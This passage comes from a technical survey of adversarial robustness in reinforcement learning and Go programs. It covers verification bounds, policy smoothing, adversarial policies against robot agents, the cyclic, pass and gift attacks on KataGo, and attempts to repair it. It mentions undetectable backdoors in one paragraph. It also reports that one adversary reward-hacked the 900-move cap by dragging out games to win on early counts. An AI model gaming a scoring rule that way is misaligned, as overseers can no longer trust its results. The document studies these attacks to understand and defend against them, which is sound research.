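2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.60 and 0.80, and the difference x₁ − x₂ between 0.20 and 0.40. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
3. Q(up) is at least 0.60 and Q(down) at most 0.40. The margin is at least 0.20, and no permitted reading can change the action.

With ε = 0.18, the same steps give Q(up) ≥ 0.34 and Q(down) ≤ 0.66, which doesn't prove that Q(up) stays above Q(down). The calculation is too pessimistic because it lets x₁ be 0.32 in one formula and 0.68 in the other at the same time.

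Linear bounds avoid this by keeping the formulas in terms of x₁ and x₂. The sum is still positive, so Q(up) = x₁ + x₂. The difference z = x₁ − x₂ now runs from −0.06 to 0.66, so its ReLU may or may not cut it off. Over that range the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its end points, 0.66(z + 0.06)/0.72. Putting this line in place of Q(down) gives

margin ≥ 0.083x₁ + 1.917x₂ − 0.055,

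which is smallest at x₁ = 0.32 and x₂ = 0.02, where it equals 0.01. That is just enough to certify the action.

At ε = 0.19 the straight line is too crude as well, so the verifier has to split the problem into two cases. Where the difference is positive, the margin equals 2x₂, which is at least 0.02. Where it is negative, Q(down) is zero and the margin is at least 0.32. The action is safe in both cases. At ε = 0.21 the agent moves down on the reading (0.5, −0.01), which is a real counterexample.

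| ε | Lower limit on the margin, intervals | Lower limit, linear bounds | True minimum, by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.18 | −0.32 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.19 | −0.36 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.21 | −0.44 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

One split was enough here because only one ReLU was undetermined. With n undetermined ReLUs, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network.

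Zhang and colleagues calculated linear bounds for Atari agents, allowing every pixel to change by one grey level. They could not certify any action of an ordinary DQN agent. When they used the same bounds to compute the smoothness penalty during training, they could certify every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. With this training, the Freeway agent scored 30 instead of 34.

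A missing certificate is weak evidence of fragility. Another Pong agent, trained with a penalty computed by gradient search, also kept all 21 points under attack, but the verifier could not certify any of its actions. The RoadRunner agent lost no points under attack either, although more than half of its actions had no certificate.

### Guaranteeing a whole episode

If the verifier certifies every action in an episode, the agent follows the same path with or without the attacker and collects the same return. This argument fails if even one action is uncertified, because the agent may then enter a state that nobody has checked. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues thought it was impossible to certify the return for most tasks.

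Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly and let individual actions change. Their method, randomised smoothing, works as follows:

1. The agent adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, both in training and in use.
2. It plays many episodes without an attacker. The share in which it reaches a target return gives a cautious estimate p of its chance of success.
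3. The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode. The perturbations of all steps, strung together as one long vector, may have a Euclidean length of at most B.
4. Under any such attack, the chance of success is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If the agent succeeds in 95% of episodes, the formula guarantees a success rate of 74% against an attacker with B = σ, but only 36% against one with B = 2σ.

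The method works because the noise already makes the agent cope with readings scattered over a wide range, and an attack that shifts this range slightly changes the distribution of readings very little. An attacker in a game has the extra advantage of observing the noise in earlier steps and adapting to it, but Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting doesn't lower the guarantee. The worst case is an attacker who uses the entire attack budget to change one number in the first observation. They also constructed a problem in which an attack achieves exactly this bound, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the game or the agent.

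Kumar and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and on shortened versions of Pong and Freeway, using 10,000 episodes for each estimate. In Cartpole and Pong, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return against every attacker was higher than an undefended agent's return under one actual attack. But each game of Pong ended after the first goal, typically about 100 steps, and they report that the guarantees "do not scale with the length of the game".

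Small changes to every frame quickly use up the budget. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, changing all 84 × 84 pixels of a frame by one grey level amounts to a Euclidean length of 84/255, or about 0.33. Over 100 frames this adds up to 0.33 × √100 = 3.3. Even if the agent wins 99% of rounds without an attacker, the formula guarantees it more than half of them only when σ exceeds 1.4, which is larger than the whole range from black to white. The linear bounds of Zhang and colleagues cover this attack for complete games of Pong. Smoothing is better suited to an attacker who makes small changes in total but can concentrate them on the moments that matter.

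In *CROP*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) limit the attacker to a perturbation of length ε at each step, so the perturbations over an episode of H steps have a combined length of at most ε√H. They prove, for instance, that the median return under attack is at least the Φ(−ε√H/σ) quantile of the returns with noise of standard deviation σ and no attack. With ε = 0.1σ, this is the 16th percentile for an episode of 100 steps and the 2nd for one of 400.

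Their sharper method builds a tree. For every state it calculates how large a perturbation must be before the agent could switch to its second choice:

r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)].

Here q₁ and q₂ are the values of the two best actions, averaged over the noise and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.026. Similar thresholds apply to the third-best action and those ranked below it. The program follows every action that an attacker of strength ε could cause, and the guaranteed return is the lowest on any branch. This method requires an environment without randomness, and the tree of branches grows quickly with ε.

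Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. Freeway agents tolerated noise up to σ = 1, and over a wide range of perturbation sizes ε, the guaranteed return equalled the return under an actual attack, so the bound was tight. In Pong, the useful noise levels were between 0.01 and 0.03, and the tree search guaranteed a return above zero only against small perturbations. The certified radius in Pong also rose and fell as the ball moved. Some agents that did equally well under attack had very different guarantees, which testing with attacks alone would not have revealed.

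Later work has not removed the basic trade-off. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), which proposes a training method to reduce it, reports that the guaranteed return of smoothed agents drops rapidly to zero as the permitted perturbation grows. Even before it reaches zero, the guaranteed return is well below what the same agent achieves without noise.

### The networks and tasks within reach

Verification tools now handle much larger networks than those in these experiments, but the largest networks they handle are not policies. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose problems range from aircraft collision avoidance to a vision transformer and VGG-16, a large image classifier. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting, as in the toy example. For an image classifier,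 the typical task is to prove that small changes to one picture do not change its label.

The organisers also face an oracle problem, because in general nobody knows in advance whether a property holds. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample. A false proof would therefore go unnoticed unless another tool found a valid counterexample. Rounding also casts doubt on many proofs, because they concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. The real network rounds, and close to a decision boundary the two can choose different actions.

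For policies, the tasks are smaller. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares tools on aircraft collision avoidance, balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and an aircraft task called Dubin's rejoin. All the policies are plain ReLU networks that choose from a short list of actions. Some of the tools map the region of states in which the policy breaks a rule, rather than only reporting whether it breaks one. For one collision-avoidance network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. A method that relies partly on sampling covered 90% of the region in 0.65 seconds, with a small error.

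Nearly all of these proofs concern a single decision. To prove a property of a whole trajectory, a verifier must repeatedly pass a set of states through the policy and a model of the environment. To be safe, it has to round the set outwards at each step, so after many steps the set contains states that the agent could never reach, and the proof fails. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for such proofs. They list policies with memory, transformers and rare failures over long episodes as open problems.

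### A certified action can be wrong

Swapping the labels of the two outputs in the toy version of Pong makes the agent move down when the ball is above the paddle, but leaves every number in the table unchanged. At ε = 0.19, the proof then guarantees that the agent will move away from the ball for every permitted reading. Guarantees for whole episodes are better in this respect because the environment supplies the reward, but a return that an attacker can't lower may still be far below what a better policy would achieve.

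The field's vocabulary can hide this. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a medical model that reads images and text, and states a condition under which "the majority vote is correct" with high probability. Here "correct" means that the vote matches the answer the model gives most often under noise, so the diagnosis may still be wrong.

A proof can establish that an action is right if somebody supplies a standard for judging it. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot must never drive forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. If the verifier finds a sensor reading that makes the robot do so, the robot has made a real error, and a person can see this without being a better driver than the robot. People can write such rules where the right action is obvious, but nobody could have written one for AlphaGo's reply at move 79 without solving the position.

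A proof also covers only the set of permitted readings, which limits its usefulness. The brightness changes that defeated Korkmaz's robustly trained agents lay outside the set used in training, so a certificate for that set would have been valid but no help against them. In Go, it is hard to define a useful set at all. Adding or moving one stone produces a different position, in which a different move may be right, so there is no reason to require the same move. A Go program also relies on tree search, which none of the methods surveyed by Marzari and colleagues is designed to handle.

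Testing cannot fill every gap that proofs leave, because a network can pass every practical test and still have hidden faults. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can hide faulty behaviour in it that no efficient test will find. Their theorem concerns deliberate sabotage and gives no estimate of how many errors honest training leaves behind.

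## Experiments with opponents trained to beat one agent

An opponent in a game can influence what an agent observes by moving, without any access to the agent's sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether this is enough to make a well-trained agent fail. They used simulated robots that compete in pairs, where each robot observes the positions of its own joints and its opponent's. The victims had learned by self-play for at least 680 million time steps, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents.

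The attacker treats the fixed victim as part of the environment, as in SA-RL, but it acts by moving its own body instead of giving the victim false readings. Gleave and colleagues trained the attackers with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims. An attacker received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or a draw. It could play any number of games against the victim but had no access to the victim's network parameters.

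In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play won 47% of the episodes. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. It never stood up in a penalty shoot-out either. In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of the bouts while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the bouts, less often than ordinary opponents did.

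These losses alone don't prove that the victims made errors, because nobody knows how often a perfect runner would get past a perfect blocker. To test whether the runner was at fault, Gleave and colleagues masked it by replacing the blocker's true position in its observations with a constant, typical starting position. The masked runner won 99% of its episodes against the same adversary. The adversary's contorted body was therefore hardly an obstacle, and the ordinary runner fell because of how its policy responded to what it observed. Masking is not a general defense, however, because the masked runner lost 78% of its episodes against the ordinary blocker, compared with 47% for the runner that could observe its opponent.

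Odd behaviour alone doesn't explain the wins. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in the blocking game and in sumo, although they won 30% to 50% of the penalty shoot-outs. The attack was much weaker between four-legged robots, where the adversary controls 15 of the numbers the victim observes, instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer inputs to control, but a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

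Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first originally had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

All of these games are zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a cooperative game, a bad result is much weaker evidence of a flaw in the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) includes a test in which two agents collect coins together. An attacker trained to minimise the reward collected no coins, and every victim scored zero, however good it was. Similarly, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a team fails far more often if one of its members acts at random. The first paper proposes a training method that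 rules out sabotage. In a cooking game, this method exposed a real weakness in the victim, which relied on its partner to walk around it clockwise.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

In a zero-sum game, exploitability measures how much a fixed policy π can lose to the opponent that suits it worst:

exploitability(π) = max_σ u(σ, π) − v*.

Here u(σ, π) is the average result of an opponent with policy σ, and v* is the result this opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. A best response is a policy σ that achieves the maximum. In Go, a win counts +1 and a loss −1. If the players take each colour equally often, the advantage of one colour cancels out and v* is 0. The exploitability is then 2w − 1, where w is the best response's win rate. It is 0 for a perfect agent, which wins at least half of its games against anyone, and 1 for an agent that some opponent always beats.

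Suppose an agent plays rock–paper–scissors and chooses rock half of the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is always to play paper, which wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter. The agent's exploitability, the most that any opponent can gain per round on average, is therefore 0.25. An attacker that has learned only to alternate between paper and rock gains 0.125 on average, because rock breaks even against this agent. Its result shows that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.125, but not that the true figure is twice as high. Any trained attacker gives only a lower bound, because a different opponent might gain more. If the attacker loses, the agent may be sound or the attacker may have trained badly.

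In Go, nobody can compute the best response exactly, since that could require searching every possible game. Timbers, Bard and colleagues from DeepMind and the University of Alberta approximate it in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). Their method trains a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does, but the search takes the opponent's moves from the policy of the agent under test. They tested the method on small games where the exact answer is known. Against policies close to perfect play, it recovered between 95% and 100% of the true exploitability.

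In larger games, a lower bound on an agent's exploitability can be far below the true value. In two-player poker without a betting limit, the learned attacker won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot, a strong program. An older method with hand-made restrictions had won 4,020 thousandths per hand from the original. If the two versions of Slumbot are about equally exploitable, the learned attacker won less than a third of what was possible.

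Timbers and colleagues trained two Go-playing versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they learned the value function. One version won about 77% of the games between them. When both used 800 simulations per move, the trained attacker won 40% of its games against this stronger version and 20% against the weaker one. An engineer who chose between them based only on direct play would therefore have picked the version that lost more often to the attacker.

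This doesn't prove that the stronger version is more exploitable, because both figures are lower bounds and better training raised them a lot. Timbers and colleagues then trained the attacker against AlphaZero with 1 simulation per move, then 10, 50 and so on up to 800. They report a win rate of around 90% with this curriculum. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, read the same chart as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. They estimate that this AlphaZero, with 800 visits, played at a level between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best human.

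### Why self-play should work and why it may not

In theory, self-play should produce a policy that no opponent can exploit. In two-player zero-sum games, idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. An equilibrium policy in such a game secures at least v* against every opponent, so its exploitability is zero.

In rock–paper–scissors, if each new agent learns to beat only the latest one, training cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each agent beats the previous one but is completely exploitable, because the next agent beats it every time. In the idealised scheme, each new policy is an exact best response to the average of all earlier ones. The shares of rock, paper and scissors in that average approach a third each, which is the equilibrium.

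In practice, a network in training takes small steps towards a better response and never computes an exact best response. Gleave and colleagues point out that training may stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change to either policy helps but a very different opponent would win. Their adversaries started as random networks, so they probably began far from the opponents the victims had met in training. A program also learns only from positions that arise in its own games.

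Game theorists call a game transitive if players can be ranked so that the higher-ranked player beats the lower-ranked one. Rock–paper–scissors is not transitive, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, which forms a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real games become more transitive as skill increases. If so, cycles should occur early in training and be gone by the time a Go program is as strong as KataGo.

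### Training an adversary against KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program available to the public, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They estimate that, without search, the network they attacked plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman from about 128 visits per move. These estimates combine ratings from matches between many programs, which assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents, but it failed for the opponent trained in this experiment.

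The attackers could play only legal moves. They could also query KataGo's network, that is, submit any position and receive its policy and value estimate, but they couldn't read the parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this kind of access. They called the training method victim-play, and it works as follows:

1. The adversary starts as a small network with random parameters and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo.
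2. It learns only from its own turns, since the aim is to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. Before each of its moves it runs a tree search. On its own turns, the search follows the usual rule. On KataGo's turns, it queries KataGo's network and draws a move from the policy.
4. When the adversary wins often enough (more than half of its games at first, later three quarters), it moves on to a stronger victim. The early victims are older versions of KataGo without search. After that, the newest version plays with more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move.

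The modified search chooses traps that an ordinary search would reject. Suppose a trap wins if KataGo replies wrongly and loses if it replies correctly. An ordinary search assumes a good reply and values the trap at close to −1. If KataGo's policy gives the wrong reply a probability of 90%, the modified search values the trap at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and plays it.

This model of the victim is accurate only when KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits, so in most experiments the adversary modeled KataGo as weaker than it was.

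### The pass attack and the dispute over scoring

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It enclosed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was stronger. KataGo then passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game.

The outcome depended on how the game was scored. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not save them, and remove them from the board. The experiment used a version of the Tromp–Taylor rules, which were written for computers. These rules count nearly all stones on the board as alive, and give a player an empty area only if no enemy stone borders it. KataGo therefore lost most of its territory because of the opponent's scattered stones. On average over 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its last move that it would win by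 about 135 points, but the game ended one move later and it lost by 86.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), who had attacked Go programs by adding stones to the board, objected to this in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They wrote that players normally capture all dead stones before applying the Tromp–Taylor rules, so the adversary "still loses to KataGo based on realistic judgments". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* argued similarly that KataGo exists to serve human players, who would find it annoying if it didn't play by human rules.

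Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo could be expected to play correctly under these rules, because its network receives the rules as input and this set was at least as common in its training as any other. They had also switched off the optional features that make it pass as a person would. A few more moves would have secured the territory, so passing was a real error under these rules. But the error was about when to stop playing, so it is little evidence of how well KataGo judges a fight. The attack also weakened when KataGo searched more. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search. At 32 visits, the adversary could no longer win.

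The next attack made the dispute largely irrelevant. Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's program so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers then repeated the whole training procedure against the modified version, and the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It also beats the unmodified KataGo, and it wins by capturing stones, which count as lost under any rules.

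### How the cyclic attack works

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The opponent captures a group, removing all its stones from the board, by filling every empty point that touches it. A player can save a surrounded group by capturing some of the surrounding stones, connecting it to a safe group, or enclosing two separate empty spaces that the opponent can't fill.

The attack proceeds in stages:

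1. The adversary places a few stones in a part of the board where KataGo is strong. They look doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds them. Its stones eventually join up in a closed ring, with the adversary's stones inside.
3. The adversary slowly builds a second, larger ring around KataGo's. It can take its time, because KataGo is far ahead and often plays elsewhere.
4. KataGo's ring is now trapped between the stones inside it and those outside. The adversary fills the remaining empty points and captures the ring.

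The adversary gives up most of the rest of the board to set this up, so it loses unless the capture succeeds. In a game that Wang and colleagues analyse in detail, KataGo played with 1,600 visits per move and estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary placed the bait around move 20 and started building the outer ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move and won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and the stones could no longer be saved.

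KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning stay wrong for much longer than AlphaGo's did in its fourth game against Lee. The estimate is above 99% for most of a typical game, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs of this type have trouble judging groups of stones that form a closed ring, which are very rare in normal games. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by changing one or two stones in a position so that the ring was no longer closed. The best moves and the fate of every group stayed the same, and at most one point changed hands, yet many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions completely differently. A few groups of units in the network's 26th layer responded strongly to whether the ring was closed, but hardly at all to a similar change in a position where the ring was already broken.

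The adversary learned this strategy gradually. After about 220 million training steps, it was attacking large groups of any shape by surrounding them with single stones that KataGo could capture. These attacks worked only against KataGo without search. From about 270 million steps, the adversary relied mainly on rings. It set traps deep enough to regularly beat KataGo with search only towards the end of its 545 million steps.

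### Win rates and the effect of search

The table gives the results of the finished adversary, which used 600 visits per move, against the unmodified KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than any person. If each side played each colour equally often, the opponent's win rate of 97.3% means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a possible 1. The figures in the last two rows are less certain. With 50 games, a measured rate of 72% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 84%.

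More search helps KataGo, but slowly. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, and the adversary still wins more than half the games. To find out why, a strong Go player on the team examined ten games in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, he identified the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo ranked a winning move first in eight of the ten positions.

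The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps. In the games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the deciding mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the ring could be captured, compared with 6.4 moves in the games against 1,600 visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to search each of five positions from games it had lost with 1 million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

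When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own. This suggests that it wins through what its network has learned about KataGo rather than by calculating further ahead.

### Cost, transfer and losses to amateurs

A win over KataGo would mean little if the attackers had simply trained a better Go program, but their adversaries took much less training than KataGo did. Wang and colleagues measured training in days of work by one V100 graphics processor. The first adversary took 20 days, the cyclic adversary took 2,223, and KataGo's network took at least 15,881, so the cyclic adversary used at most 14% as much computation as KataGo. A version of it with about half as much training won 94% of its games against the modified KataGo at 4,096 visits. This is still a lot of computation for routine testing. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes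 MADRID, a method that needs less computation. It searches for situations that an agent handles badly and does not train an opponent.

The adversary's games against people are the best evidence that it isn't a strong player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with one colour and by 65.5 with the other. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public in a month on a Go server, and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats every human, and human amateurs beat the adversary, so Go is not transitive even at superhuman strength. The adversary's search assumed that people would reply like KataGo, which must have lost it some games. But Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have changed much, because the adversary does poorly even against some other versions of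 KataGo.

A very early version of KataGo resists the fully trained adversary better than later versions do, apparently without recognising the trap. When it is ahead, it makes many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the ring.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both running at superhuman settings. Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary was at a disadvantage because its search kept predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Wang noted in an online comment that the adversary won these games with the cyclic attack as well. People have since learned to carry out the attack themselves, and according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, new adversaries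 have beaten the defences that followed.

### How people can check the errors of a stronger player

Judging a move in Go usually requires comparing plans that affect the whole board for a hundred moves or more, and KataGo does this better than any person. But it takes no skill to see that the cyclic attack has worked, because KataGo loses a large group of stones and suddenly goes from leading to trailing. An expert can work backwards from the capture to the last position in which KataGo could still have saved the ring. The fight is confined to one area and lasts only a few moves, so a person can work through the possible replies. Wang and colleagues think that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move in the game described above.

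The expert also knows in hindsight which group died, while KataGo's search had to find the danger among everything else happening on the board. A person could therefore plausibly be right about the five positions in which KataGo went wrong with a billion visits. In eight of the ten easier positions, KataGo's search reached the same conclusion as the expert when it ran for longer.

People can check only some errors in this way. The expert chose positions with clearly right and wrong moves, because in many others a player can postpone the decision with a threat that the opponent has to answer. KataGo may have made other, unnoticed errors in the same games. Nobody can locate the errors that AlphaZero must have made in its losses to AlphaGo Zero, either. An adversary that plays like a beginner can exploit only errors with drastic consequences, which are the easiest for people to confirm. If KataGo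 also makes errors that only another superhuman player could exploit, this method is unlikely to find them.

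## Attempts to repair Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes three attempts to repair KataGo against the cyclic attack. All three repaired programs lost most of their games to at least one newly trained adversary. One of the repairs was to include positions from the attack in KataGo's training. This seemed likely to work, because a novice can learn in a few minutes to escape the attack by capturing the adversary's stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Go is also a favourable case for defence, because KataGo is already far stronger than any person, an attacker can make only legal moves, and perfect play would be both the strongest policy and the least exploitable.

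### What it means for a Go program to be robust

No set B(s) of slightly altered observations makes sense in Go, so Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three other ways.

A program is human-robust if a person of ordinary skill could not do substantially better, consistently and on purpose, by taking over some of its decisions. A hypothetical observer who knows the truth about every position chooses which decisions to hand over, at any point in the game. Otherwise the person would have to foresee the program's failures or outplay it for a whole game. The observer gives no hint about which move to play. The person must do better on purpose because bad habits sometimes help by luck. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, which can accidentally spoil a trap, but they stop doing this as they improve.

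A program could meet this standard and still choose wrong moves in unverifiable states.

Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games, say half, without searching more than the victim does. Nobody can calculate this minimum, since an untried method may need less computation, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit. Repeating the victim's own training gives a trivial upper limit, because it produces an equally strong opponent, which wins half of the games. An attack is therefore informative only if it takes much less computation than training the victim did.

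Inference-compute robustness measures how quickly the victim's results against the adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim is poor at correcting its errors by searching longer.

### KataGo's training on cyclic positions

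In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. They added more positions as players online found other versions of the attack, and the share of games rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides in these games, so when it loses because it misjudged a ring of stones, training on the result corrects its estimates.

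The same kind of repair had worked before. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening, until the developers added positions from it to the training. But a ring can take many shapes and sizes and lie almost anywhere on the board, so training has to cover more variations than it does for a single opening.

The repaired networks stopped losing to the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 and May 2024 networks, which had received 3.3 and 4.7 times as much training on such positions. They report that retraining the adversary raised its win rate from 0% to as much as 92%. KataGo presumably used fewer than 4,096 visits in those games, because at 4,096 visits the retrained adversaries won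 65% against the December 2023 network and 75% against the May 2024 network.

KataGo was still vulnerable after several times as much training on known traps. The rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that the repair made KataGo worse, however, because the three adversaries had different amounts of training and KataGo's network had a new design by December.

The new adversaries used the same basic attack with different details. The one trained against the December network built nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the repair had made most other versions of the attack unreliable. In February 2024, the developers added positions from this adversary's games to the training, and by May its win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Another adversary then found a larger, oblong ring that the May network misjudged. Its training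 started from the May 2023 adversary and took 293 more V100 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo's network. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not test these, so their results don't establish how vulnerable the later networks are.

### The gift attack

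Tseng and colleagues looked for a different kind of attack by training an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, against the December network. It learned a trap that depends on superko, the rule against repeating an earlier whole-board position.

The adversary sets up a position where KataGo can add a stone to one of its own, exposing both to capture. KataGo plays this move although it gains nothing, and the adversary takes the two stones. KataGo now needs to capture one stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. A group of the adversary's stones that had been dead comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game. A person would connect the stones instead of offering them. The failure is odd because KataGo trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid.

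The adversary won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the December network is superhuman at 64. The adversary's win rate fell sharply when KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. After the developers added positions from these games to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May network at 512 visits. It never beat the older network that Wang and colleagues had attacked, even when that network used only 4 visits. The older network may still have the weakness, because KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudge positions from the gift games.

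During training, the adversary first exploited a flaw in the experiment. The researchers had limited each game to 900 moves and scored unfinished games as they stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with repetitive fights until 59% of games reached the limit. It could be ahead on the premature count in a game it was losing, so such a win was not evidence of an error by the victim. Counting unfinished games as losses for the adversary reduced their share to 22%, and penalizing them more than any ordinary loss reduced it to zero.

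### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's own training used few cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough repair that didn't rely on people to select the positions. They started with the network and the adversary from the original attack and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate stops rising.
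2. Freeze the new KataGo and train the adversary against it, until the adversary wins most of its games or has used up its computing budget.

In every round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries were very weak players by ordinary standards. Repairing a known weakness took far less compute than finding the next one. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total, and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

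KataGo never trained against the ninth adversary, which won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries used rings, which differed in size, position and, above all, the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against all nine adversaries in the same way.

Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the final KataGo, starting from the same early stage as the gift attack and without using the versions in between. It built its trap from bamboo joints, shapes in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. These are normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can connect on the other. In one game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, KataGo formed the first joint at move 24, and a large ring had emerged by move 102. The adversary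 surrounded the ring and threatened to cut one of the joints. KataGo connected the joint, which filled the ring's last safe empty point, and the adversary captured the whole ring. KataGo could have saved it by capturing one of the many stones the adversary had left exposed.

The new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another adversary, which opened its games by passing several times, dropped from 91% to 5%. The table collects these results, and its last column compares each adversary's total training, including the earlier stages it started from, with KataGo's.

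| KataGo network | Attack | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Share of KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

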